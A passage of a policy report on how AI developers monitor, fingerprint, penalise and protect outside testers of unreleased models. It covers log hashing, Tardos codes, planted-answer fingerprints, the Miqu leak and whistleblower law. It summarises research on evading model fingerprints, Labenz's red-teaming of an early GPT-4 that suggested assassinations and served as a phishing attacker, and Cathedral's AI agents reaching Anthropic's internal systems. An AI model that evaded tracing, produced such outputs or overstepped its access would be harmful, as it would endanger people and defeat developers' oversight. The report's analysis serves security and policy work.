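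A simpler arrangement is for the evaluator to keep complete transcripts and produce them if the developer has a specific reason for suspicion. The evaluator could delete or edit incriminating transcripts, but the developer could guard against this with two checks that don't require it to read any prompts. It could have the evaluator send it a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. It could also compare the number of requests in the log with its own count. If the log contained 4,800 requests and the developer's servers had handled 5,000, the log would be missing 200.

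A third party, not necessarily a person, could also do the reading. *Auditor in a box* proposes "ZDR-lite", a relaxed form of zero data retention in which the developer may monitor only for safety issues that both sides have agreed on. A language model would do the checking, and both sides would have to trust the model and the computing environment it runs in. They would still have to settle what the model should look for and what happens when it makes a mistake.

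Google's double-blind pilot with AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute put more weight on privacy. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so it could not have used the transcripts to look for misuse. That is acceptable for a fixed set of test questions, but it would be much riskier with a red teamer who improvises for weeks on a model without safeguards.

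### What developers disclose about monitoring testers

Almost all of these published terms concern customers, and little has been published about monitoring evaluators of unreleased models. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had given testers access "with security controls in place", but did not explain what it logs or who decides when testers need zero data retention. It lists monitoring among the controls on Daybreak but gives few details. Anthropic's retention rules cover approved partners who use Mythos but do not mention evaluators of its unreleased models. Isaac and colleagues write that Google has long used "zero-logging protocols" for outside tests, but do not describe the protocols.

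Developers do not appear to have discovered the LLaMA, Sora or Mythos Preview breaches through logs. They may have caught other testers this way and dealt with them privately, so these cases are only weak evidence that monitoring fails.

Developers have reason to keep their detection rules secret, since a dishonest tester could use them to avoid being caught. That does not justify secrecy about which records they keep, how long they keep them and who may read them. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of this information for business customers. Evaluators need it at least as much, because they have to decide whether to run their private tests on the developer's servers.

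## Tracing a leaked model or document to its source

A developer's logs cover only its own servers, so they can't help trace a confidential report or a copy of the weights after a tester has downloaded it. Instead, the developer can give each recipient a copy with slight hidden differences, called a fingerprint, and record who got which. If a copy turns up in public, the developer checks its fingerprint against the record. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, expected the threat of detection to deter people from passing copies on.

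### Marked copies of a document

Before sending a confidential report on an unreleased model to 200 testers, a developer can pick 20 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "began" or "started", and choose between them at random for each tester. This allows 1,048,576 versions, so the developer can easily give every tester a different one.

Suppose a developer gives 200 testers copies of a document that vary at 20 places, with one of two wordings chosen at random at each place. One tester leaks a copy, and a newspaper prints an excerpt that covers 12 of the places. The leaker's copy matches the excerpt at all 12. An innocent tester's copy has an even chance of matching at each place, so the probability that it matches at all 12 is 1 in 4,096. With 199 innocent testers, the developer should expect about 0.05 false matches, so about one such leak in 20 would leave it with a second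 suspect.

| Marked places in the excerpt | Chance that a given innocent tester matches | Expected false matches among 199 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0002 |

A short quotation is nearly useless for tracing. Editing also weakens the evidence. If the developer accepts a match at 11 of the 12 marked places to allow for one changed word, the expected number of false matches rises to about 0.6. A journalist who paraphrases the report removes all the marks.

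The developer could instead vary the facts in each copy, for instance by giving some testers a benchmark score of 71.3 percent and others 71.4. Such a mark might survive a paraphrase. But the developer would then be giving false results to some of the people it had asked to check its work, which seems a serious drawback.

### When recipients compare copies

Two testers who compare their copies will see a mark wherever the wording differs. Boneh and Shaw's answer to this problem relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can find and change the marks where their copies differ, but not the marks where the copies match, because nothing there looks unusual. This assumption is optimistic for text, since colluders can also rewrite sentences they have no reason to suspect.

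Even under this assumption, 20 places are too few to identify two colluding testers among 200. Two testers' copies agree at about 10 places and differ at about 10. If the colluders mix their wordings evenly where they differ, the leaked copy matches each of them at about 15 places. An innocent tester matches at 10 on average, but about 2 percent match at 15 or more by chance, so about four of the 198 innocent testers would look at least as guilty as the two colluders.

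*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) showed how to trace at least one colluder reliably with a much longer fingerprint. The developer labels the two wordings at each place 0 and 1. For each place, it draws a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient wording 1 with that probability instead of tossing a fair coin.

When a copy leaks, the developer scores each recipient at the places where the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one with a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points. If *p* is 0.01, sharing the rare wording adds almost 10 points, while lacking it subtracts only 0.1. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average. Colluders' scores tend to build up because the leaked wordings had to come from their own copies. The developer accuses anyone whose total exceeds a fixed threshold.

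Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, restate the number of marked places that Tardos's code needs:

*m* = 100 × *c*² × ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

Here *c* is the largest number of colluders the developer wants to withstand, *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the developer has 200 testers and wants to withstand 10 colluders, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. It divides that chance by 200, so *ε* is 1 in 200,000. The logarithm is 12.2, which rounds up to 13, so the code needs 100 × 100 × 13 = 130,000 places. Withstanding 20 colluders would take 520,000 places, four times as many, because the code's length grows with the square of the number of colluders.

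Later work brought these numbers down. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues concluded in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (2006) that a code about five times shorter is enough for typical error rates, which would mean about 26,000 places in this example. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, codes at least 16 times shorter than the original worked, which would mean about 8,100 places. No report has 8,100 places with two interchangeable wordings. Even a two-hour film would hold only about 840 marks, based on Škorić and colleagues' estimate of about seven per minute of video for a typical system. Marking a document can catch a tester who leaks alone, but it offers little protection against a group that cooperates, as the artists behind the Sora protest did.

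Tardos's guarantee protecting innocent recipients holds however many people collude, but the guarantee of catching someone holds only up to *c* colluders. Blayer and Tassa consider this the right priority, because accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a pirate. They would even accept a 75 percent chance of catching no one, reasoning that pirates leak repeatedly and the distributor would catch one after about four leaks. This argument suits films better than model weights, because a developer whose model leaks once has already lost control of it, and the leaker may never do it again.

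### Secret prompts with planted answers

A developer can put far more marks in a model's weights than in a document, because the weights consist of billions of numbers that can be altered slightly. But the developer may never see the leaked file, because someone with a stolen copy can keep it on a private server and let others use it only through a website. Many model fingerprints are therefore designed to be detected from the model's answers.

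Before handing over a copy of a model, the developer trains it to give an unusual answer to each of a set of secret prompts. If a suspicious service appears later, the developer sends it the prompts like any other customer and counts the planted answers. Researchers also use "fingerprint" for marks that are the same in every copy. These marks can show whose model it is but not which recipient leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving changes to the model as separate capabilities.

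Planting many answers without damaging the model is difficult. The host of a stolen copy can filter out prompts that are random strings of characters, while training on ordinary questions with random answers distorts the model's normal behaviour. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose answers that are sensible but uncommon. For each question, they ranked the possible next words by probability, set aside the most likely words that together made up 80 percent of the probability, and picked at random from the next three.

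With this method they planted 24,576 answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. They report that this is about 100 times as many as earlier methods allowed. When they planted 8,192 answers and then trained the model further on the data used for Stanford's Alpaca, over 60 percent of the answers, or about 4,900, survived.

Measures that protect a model's normal behaviour also reduce the share of planted answers that survive further training. With 1,024 planted answers and these measures in place, a model scored 61.1 on a set of benchmarks and 77 percent of the answers survived. Without the measures, 97 percent survived but the score fell to 58.0.

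Developers need many marks partly because the host of a stolen copy can record the prompts that a developer uses to prove its case and block them afterwards. Using more prompts also makes an unrelated model less likely to match by chance. Nasery and colleagues prove that the probability of an unrelated model returning more than *m* of *M* planted answers is at most exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²), where *k* is the number of candidate words for each answer. With three candidates and 100 prompts, the probability of more than 60 matches is less than one in a million.

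To identify recipients, the developer gives each copy a different random selection of the marks. In an experiment with 2,048 copies, each copy had about a 24 percent chance of receiving any given mark. Three recipients pooled their copies and answered each question by comparing the three models' responses. The method almost always identified one of them when there were more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy. Three such copies have about 29 marks in common, and on those questions the colluders see three identical answers and have no reason to suspect a mark.

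The number of marks needed to guarantee that developers can trace a leak rises steeply with the number of colluders. Going from three colluders to four multiplies the theoretical requirement by about 25. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely because running several models for every question is expensive. But colluders can average their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy.

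### Marks that take seconds to add

Training a separate copy for every recipient is slow, and several recent methods avoid it. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a method that changes only how a model represents a secret trigger, which is different for each recipient. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, prepared a set of small, compatible changes to the weights and gave each recipient a unique combination.

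Liu and colleagues' method works on mixture-of-experts models, which process each word with only a few of their many components, called experts. A secret trigger in the prompt causes the marked model to choose particular experts. In the standard version, each copy has 16 marks with four possible values each. Preparing the bank of marks took one to two hours on a single chip for the two models they timed, and assembling a new copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. With up to 10,000 recipients, they traced every unmodified copy correctly when they could inspect the weights. When they could see only the model's output text, they recovered the complete fingerprint from 234 of 240 copies.

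The five models tested kept an average of 96.9 percent of their accuracy after being marked, but the loss was uneven, and one model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8 to 49.9. A business customer might accept that, but an evaluator who received this copy would underestimate what the model can do. Planted answers are also a form of hidden behaviour, so an evaluator who searches a model for secret triggers might find the developer's fingerprint and report it as a flaw. A developer that gives evaluators marked copies should at least tell them so and check that the marks do not change the results.

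Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98 percent of the marks after a round of ordinary further training. The test was light, with 300 steps of two texts each, and a recipient who adapts a model for their own purposes may train it for much longer.

For simulated colluders who average their models' weights, the table gives the largest tested group size at which the method correctly named at least one colluder in every trial.

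| Marks in each copy | Possible values of each mark | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 16 | 4 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The result for 100 colluders among 100 recipients means little, since everyone is guilty. The other results are impressive for such short fingerprints, given that Tardos's formula requires 130,000 places to withstand 10 colluders. Short fingerprints work here mainly because averaging preserves a lot of information. If three of five colluders have the same value for a mark, the averaged weights reveal that proportion, whereas a mixed document contains only one wording at each place. But colluders may combine their copies in other ways, and these results cover only averaging, whereas Tardos's guarantee covers any strategy that respects the marking assumption. When the evidence is ambiguous,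 the method identifies nobody, which protects innocent recipients but lets some leakers go.

The designers of these methods ran all of these tests themselves. Independent tests have been less favourable to developers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes, including the one that fitted 24,576 marks, while keeping the model useful. Their attacks target checks that rely on the model's answers, so a developer who obtains the leaked file might still be able to identify it from the weights. Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the weights as the main test, and note that a developer might obtain them through a court order.

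Neither approach helps if nobody finds the copy. If a thief runs a stolen model offline and keeps quiet, the developer has nothing to test.

### The Miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, a link appeared on 4chan the same day, and people who tried the model noticed that it performed well. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a compressed version of a model from the French AI company Mistral. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's own models.

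A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Mistral had built the model quickly on top of Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company apparently did not plan to have the model removed. Mensch's only comment on the Hugging Face page was that the poster "might consider attribution".

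Mistral had marked the leaked copy and knew where the leak came from, but Mensch did not say that the watermark had led the company to the employee, so the case is not clear evidence that fingerprinting can trace a leak. He also did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark. If they all had the same one, Mistral could have used it to confirm that the model was its own, but not to tell which customer had leaked it. The company may have identified the source in some other way. It had only a few early customers and could have asked each of them, or the employee may have confessed.

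Later research does not settle the question. Liu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, mention the leak as a reason to trace individual copies, but their source is the VentureBeat article. The 2025 paper on evading fingerprints describes Miqu only as a proprietary model that had been privately shared under early access. The case shows that marking a copy does not necessarily prevent a leak. It is unclear whether the employee knew about the watermark, so the case provides little evidence about whether a known mark would have deterred the leak.

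### What a match proves

Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. Suppose 200 evaluation firms each receive a fingerprinted copy of a report, and 40 people at one firm can open its copy. If that copy leaks, the fingerprint identifies the firm but not which of the 40 people was responsible. The leaker may also be someone outside the firm. Liu and colleagues assume that some copies will leak through theft or a weakness in a supplier's systems. In that case, the tester whose copy matches is a victim, though they may have been careless.

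The developer could mark a separate copy for each person, but this makes accidental matches more common. With 8,000 people instead of 200 firms, an excerpt that covers 12 marked places would match about two innocent people. The excerpt would have to cover 18 places to bring the expected number of innocent matches below 0.05 again. It may be easier to trace the leak to a firm and then use the firm's access records to see who opened the file.

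A developer can also overstate the strength of a match by treating 1 in 4,096, the chance that a given innocent tester matches the excerpt, as the chance that a matching tester is innocent. Suppose the developer thinks the excerpt is equally likely to have come from a tester's copy or from an internal draft whose wording nobody recorded. If it came from the draft, there is about a 5 percent chance that some tester matches by accident. When exactly one tester matches, there is therefore also about a 5 percent chance that the excerpt came from the draft and the tester did nothing wrong. That is nearly 200 times 1 in 4,096, and probably too high to justify ending a contract without other evidence. Marking the developer's internal copies as well would remove much of this doubt.

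A tester may also have reason to distrust the developer's record of who received which version, since a developer that wrote it after the leak could accuse anyone. The developer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the record before sending out the copies, then revealing the record if a dispute arises. *RAFP* (2025) similarly proposes public, timestamped hashes for proving ownership of a model, along with a check that unrelated models do not give the planted answers. *iSeal* (2025) would let only an independent judge send the secret prompts. *FIT-Print* (2025) relies on a trusted institution to register fingerprints, but notes that no such institution exists yet.

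A hash proves that the record is old, but not that the leak came from the tester. The developer could have kept a duplicate of the tester's copy, and one of its employees could have leaked it. Cryptographers developed asymmetric fingerprinting for this problem, so that the distributor never sees the recipient's finished copy. *Communication Optimal Tardos-Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* presents a version for large files that builds on Tardos's code. A simpler precaution is for the developer to delete each marked copy after delivery and keep only the record of its marks, although the tester would have to trust that the developer had deleted it.

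## Penalties, legal remedies and protections for testers

A developer that has traced a breach to a tester can respond with anything from a private warning to a lawsuit. It needs little proof for the milder responses, because it controls access and can usually withdraw it on suspicion alone. In court, it needs evidence of a breach and, for most remedies, of harm. Lawsuits are also slow, and a secret about an unreleased model may lose its value within weeks.

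### From a warning to a lawsuit

The table lists the main responses from mild to severe. The legal tests are simplified and follow US law, which applies to many of the largest developers.

| Response | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing |
| Loss of access | Usually nothing, unless the contract requires a breach |
| Suspension of a whole programme | Usually nothing |
| Exclusion from future work | Nothing |
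| Contract damages | A valid contract, a breach, and a loss that the breach caused |
| Injunction (a court order to do or stop something) | A legal wrong and harm that money cannot repair; the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest |
| Trade-secret claim | A valuable secret, reasonable steps to protect it, and someone who improperly took, used or disclosed it |
| Copyright claim | Ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of the protected material |
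| Computer-misuse claim | Intentional access without permission or beyond it, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 |

Loss of access is the penalty with the clearest record of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it does describe an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult because Midjourney also bans credit cards and email addresses.

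These researchers were using released products under ordinary terms of service. A tester with a negotiated contract may have stronger rights, such as notice before termination, but the published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts do not cover this. A developer can also suspend all testers' access without knowing who broke the rules, as OpenAI did with its Sora artists.

Exclusion from future work may be a far heavier penalty for a contractor than the loss of one login. After the data breach at Mercor that helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview, Meta paused its contracts with the company, according to Tom's Hardware. Mercor also faced several class actions over users' personal information.

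A developer that wants compensation has to put a figure on its loss, which is difficult when the harm is the disclosure of a secret. If a tester reveals a launch date two weeks early, the developer would have to show what business or advantage it lost as a result. A contract can fix a sum in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm. An injunction avoids the calculation and can stop a tester who is about to publish, but it achieves much less once thousands of people have the leaked material.

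If a competitor uses training methods that it knows a tester leaked in breach of a duty, the developer may have a trade-secret claim against both the tester and the competitor. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent takedown notices based on copyright, although it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

The main US computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. An evaluator who uses an approved account for private commercial work has therefore probably breached only the contract. An outsider who borrows that account runs a greater risk of violating the Act.

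Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the US Copyright Office's exemptions give researchers only limited protection. Longpre and colleagues report that security researchers have faced claims under the computer-misuse law, and that OpenAI, when the *New York Times* sued it, argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

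News coverage of the LLaMA, Sora, Miqu and Mythos Preview leaks mentions no lawsuit against a tester, though a dispute under a confidential contract may end in private arbitration.

### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the red teamer Nathan Labenz describes his removal in detail. He writes that in August 2022 OpenAI gave his company, Waymark, a preview of the model that became GPT-4. He asked to join a safety review and became one of about 30 red teamers. He then tested the model unpaid for two months, working 80 hours a week.

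The early version tried to satisfy almost any request. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this version still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company did not have the model under control. He asked whether it had set any conditions for release, and staff would not tell him. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

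Labenz had also consulted a fellow red teamer, who told OpenAI about their conversation. The company soon removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard that he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". By his account, staff also told the board member that he was not to be trusted, and she said she would handle the matter internally from then on.

This is only Labenz's account, and it does not establish that OpenAI removed him for approaching the board. He was told the reason was his contact with outsiders, and he had discussed the model with friends outside the company. If his terms required secrecy, those discussions probably breached them. It is harder to call a conversation with a director a leak, because the board's job is to oversee the company. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the board lost contact with someone who knew the model well and had doubts about its safety.

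OpenAI still had influence over Labenz after his removal. He had written a prompt that made GPT-4 act as a phishing attacker, and it worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. He says he kept quiet about this partly to avoid publicising a criminal use and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

### When a penalty deters

A tester who weighs costs and benefits will keep to a term if

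*G* < *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from breaking the term, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss if the developer finds out. The table applies this condition to three testers, with invented figures.

| Tester | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that lives on repeat access | $50,000 | 20% | $3 million | $600,000 | Yes |
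| Artist with one month's early access | $5,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Contractor's employee | $1,000 | 1% | $60,000 | $600 | No |

The evaluator has years of future work to lose, and other developers might stop trusting it. Even a fairly low chance of detection therefore outweighs a large gain.

The artist resembles the Sora protesters, who announced their own breach. Better monitoring would make no difference, because detection is already certain. The developer would have to increase what the artist loses by leaking, for example by paying each artist $10,000 at the end of the programme if nothing had leaked. OpenAI does something similar for people who attack its biological safeguards. OpenAI announced that in 2026 it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that defeats all the safeguards, from $25,000 to $50,000. An accepted applicant who publishes such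 an attack instead of reporting it gives up the money.

The contractor's employee has a job to lose but little chance of being caught. Raising the chance of detection from 1 to 5 percent would increase the expected loss to $3,000, which would be enough to deter a breach. Raising the penalty instead might not work, since an employee with modest savings can't pay damages of $1 million. The group that used Mythos Preview reportedly avoided hacking requests to lower *p*, the chance that Anthropic would detect it. The contractor itself could lose the developer as a client, so it has a reason to supervise its staff if it expects the developer to hear about a breach.

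The condition covers only the tester's own gain and loss. A tester who shares a login for a favour worth $1,000 may enable an attack that costs other people millions. When the possible harm is that large, a developer can't rely on deterrence alone and should also use barriers, such as limiting access to approved network addresses.

Deterrence also works poorly against accidents, because nobody chooses them. A severe penalty may make an evaluator check its sandbox more carefully, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to hide mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a partial solution for AI companies under audit. A company that finds, promptly discloses and corrects its own violation could receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. An access agreement could offer testers the same terms. An evaluator that discovered an open internet connection would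 then be better off reporting it that day than waiting for the developer to find it.

The risk of losing access can also deter conduct the contract allows. Suppose the evaluator in the table thinks that publishing an accurate but embarrassing report has a 5 percent chance of ending its access. The expected cost of publishing is then $150,000. This can deter the evaluator even if the developer never makes a threat, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer had punished an evaluator or its contract had simply ended.

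The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators a little bargaining power. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. However, the duty to use them does not apply if a model is already proven comparably safe or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company can also replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one, as long as the replacement is qualified and independent.

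### Reports to officials

The law limits what a developer can punish, though some of these limits cover outside testers better than others. Since 2016, US law has given individuals immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The individual does not have to be the developer's employee, so the immunity can protect someone who works for an external evaluator.

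The immunity is narrow in other ways. A model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law, so the developer may still be able to sue for breach of contract, and it can stop offering access. A tester who goes to a journalist or a foreign government gets no immunity. The rule would have given Labenz little protection, because he spoke to friends and a company director rather than to an official or a lawyer.

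California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, is more specific to AI but covers fewer people. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not silence these employees or retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. External evaluators do much the same work but are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 probably does not protect even the METR team inside Anthropic against retaliation by Anthropic. Testers, like other members of the public, can report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but without the protection that covered employees have.

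EU law is broader. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act extends the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive counts the early termination of a contract for services as retaliation, and it also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work. An evaluation firm could therefore have a claim if a developer dropped it because one of its staff had reported a breach.

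Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. The directive may not protect an artist who tried a model as a customer rather than through work. It is also unclear how far it would protect an American evaluator of an American company, even if that company sells its model in Europe.

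A contract can give testers more freedom than any of these laws. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rules for its partners in Project Glasswing. According to Quartz (2026), partners previously had to keep their findings within the programme. The new terms let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. Partners do not have to suspect a crime or show that they are whistleblowers.

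### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer similar assurances to researchers who have no contract. They propose two voluntary commitments, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who investigate its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. Both would cover research on any output that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and instructions for attacks.

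The proposal covers models that the public can already use, so it would not directly protect a tester of an unreleased model, but it addresses the same fear of punishment for honest work. The evidence for that fear comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. They describe researchers who delay work, choose tamer problems or share findings only with close contacts because they don't know how a company will react. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed towards people who chose to do safety research and leaves out anyone the risk had deterred.

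The legal safe harbour does not protect testers from criminal prosecution, because a company can give up only its own right to sue. The US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the computer-misuse law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, said this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who makes an image generator produce illegal images to test its filters may commit a crime in some countries, whatever the developer has promised.

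Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users could not gain protection just by claiming to act in good faith, because it would depend on what they did, which a court could examine afterwards. To qualify, researchers would need to have obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, and be able to justify their actions. Someone who sold a working attack would not qualify, even if they had called themselves a researcher from the beginning.

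This reply is convincing for lawsuits, where a court has time to examine what happened, but less so for account suspensions. While the requests are still arriving, a developer must decide whether to close the account. At that point, a researcher's attempts to defeat the safeguards look much like an attacker's, and waiting may let an attack succeed.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this difficulty. Universities, public bodies or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own API keys. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, which gives it a reason to choose carefully. Alternatively, a company could let suspended researchers appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer. An honest researcher would still have no access while waiting for a decision. Vetting in advance may exclude critics if the company picks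 only a few friendly partners.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests of its interface but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary that several researchers behind the proposal wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

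In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith AI researchers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the research, and promises to confirm that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them. The statement gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product.

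The text lifts restrictions in terms of service and usage policies but does not mention confidentiality agreements. If a developer used it for privileged testers, a tester could attack an unreleased model without fear of a lawsuit but still be sued for publishing the result.

Large developers have kept tighter control over research on their own models. In a May 2026 version of its bug bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who look for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, including attacks that succeed in hijacking a user's AI agent at least half the time. It handles jailbreaks through private campaigns, which researchers must apply to join. Neither company's bounty gives everyone who tries a jailbreak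 the broad protection that Longpre and colleagues had in mind.

### Cathedral and the question of who decides

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that a company should not be the only judge of good faith. Under its bounty rules, however, Anthropic has "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, and its promise not to sue applies only if it decides that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

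A dispute in October 2026 involved Cathedral, a security startup taking part in the bounty programme. Its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' software. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral wrote in a draft report that the agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations.

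Cathedral had no privileged access to a model, so it was not a tester in the usual sense, but its dispute with Anthropic was over conduct that any access agreement may have to address. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done in the company's systems, and Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

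The rules leave room for this argument. They tell researchers to exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and not to read communications deliberately. A researcher who has found a way into a company's Slack might prove it with a list of channel names, or might think only a message would convince anyone. The rules also require researchers to report any data they accessed inadvertently, but an AI agent may open hundreds of files in a few minutes, so even an honest team could leave something out of its report.

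Anthropic was in a good position to know what had happened. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. But Anthropic had also written the rules, suffered the intrusion and faced an embarrassing report, and those rules let it decide whether Cathedral kept its protection from a lawsuit. Outsiders therefore had little reason to trust Anthropic's judgement, even if it was correct.

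Cathedral sells cybersecurity and stood to gain from a dramatic result. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had also reportedly been involved in an earlier conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw, but a researcher can break the rules while finding a serious flaw.

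Under HackerOne's safe harbour for ordinary security research, a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should both look to common best practices in the field. Cathedral appealed to such practices, so this standard would not have ended its dispute with Anthropic without someone independent to apply it. Anthropic and Cathedral could each give their logs to a reviewer bound to secrecy, who would check which files the agents had opened and whether Cathedral had reported them. An access agreement could name such a reviewer before testing begins and require the developer to wait for the reviewer's finding before suing a tester or barring them from future work. The developer would still need to be able to suspend access immediately, because a review may take weeks and an intruder could act within hours.

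## Data-use agreements in genomics

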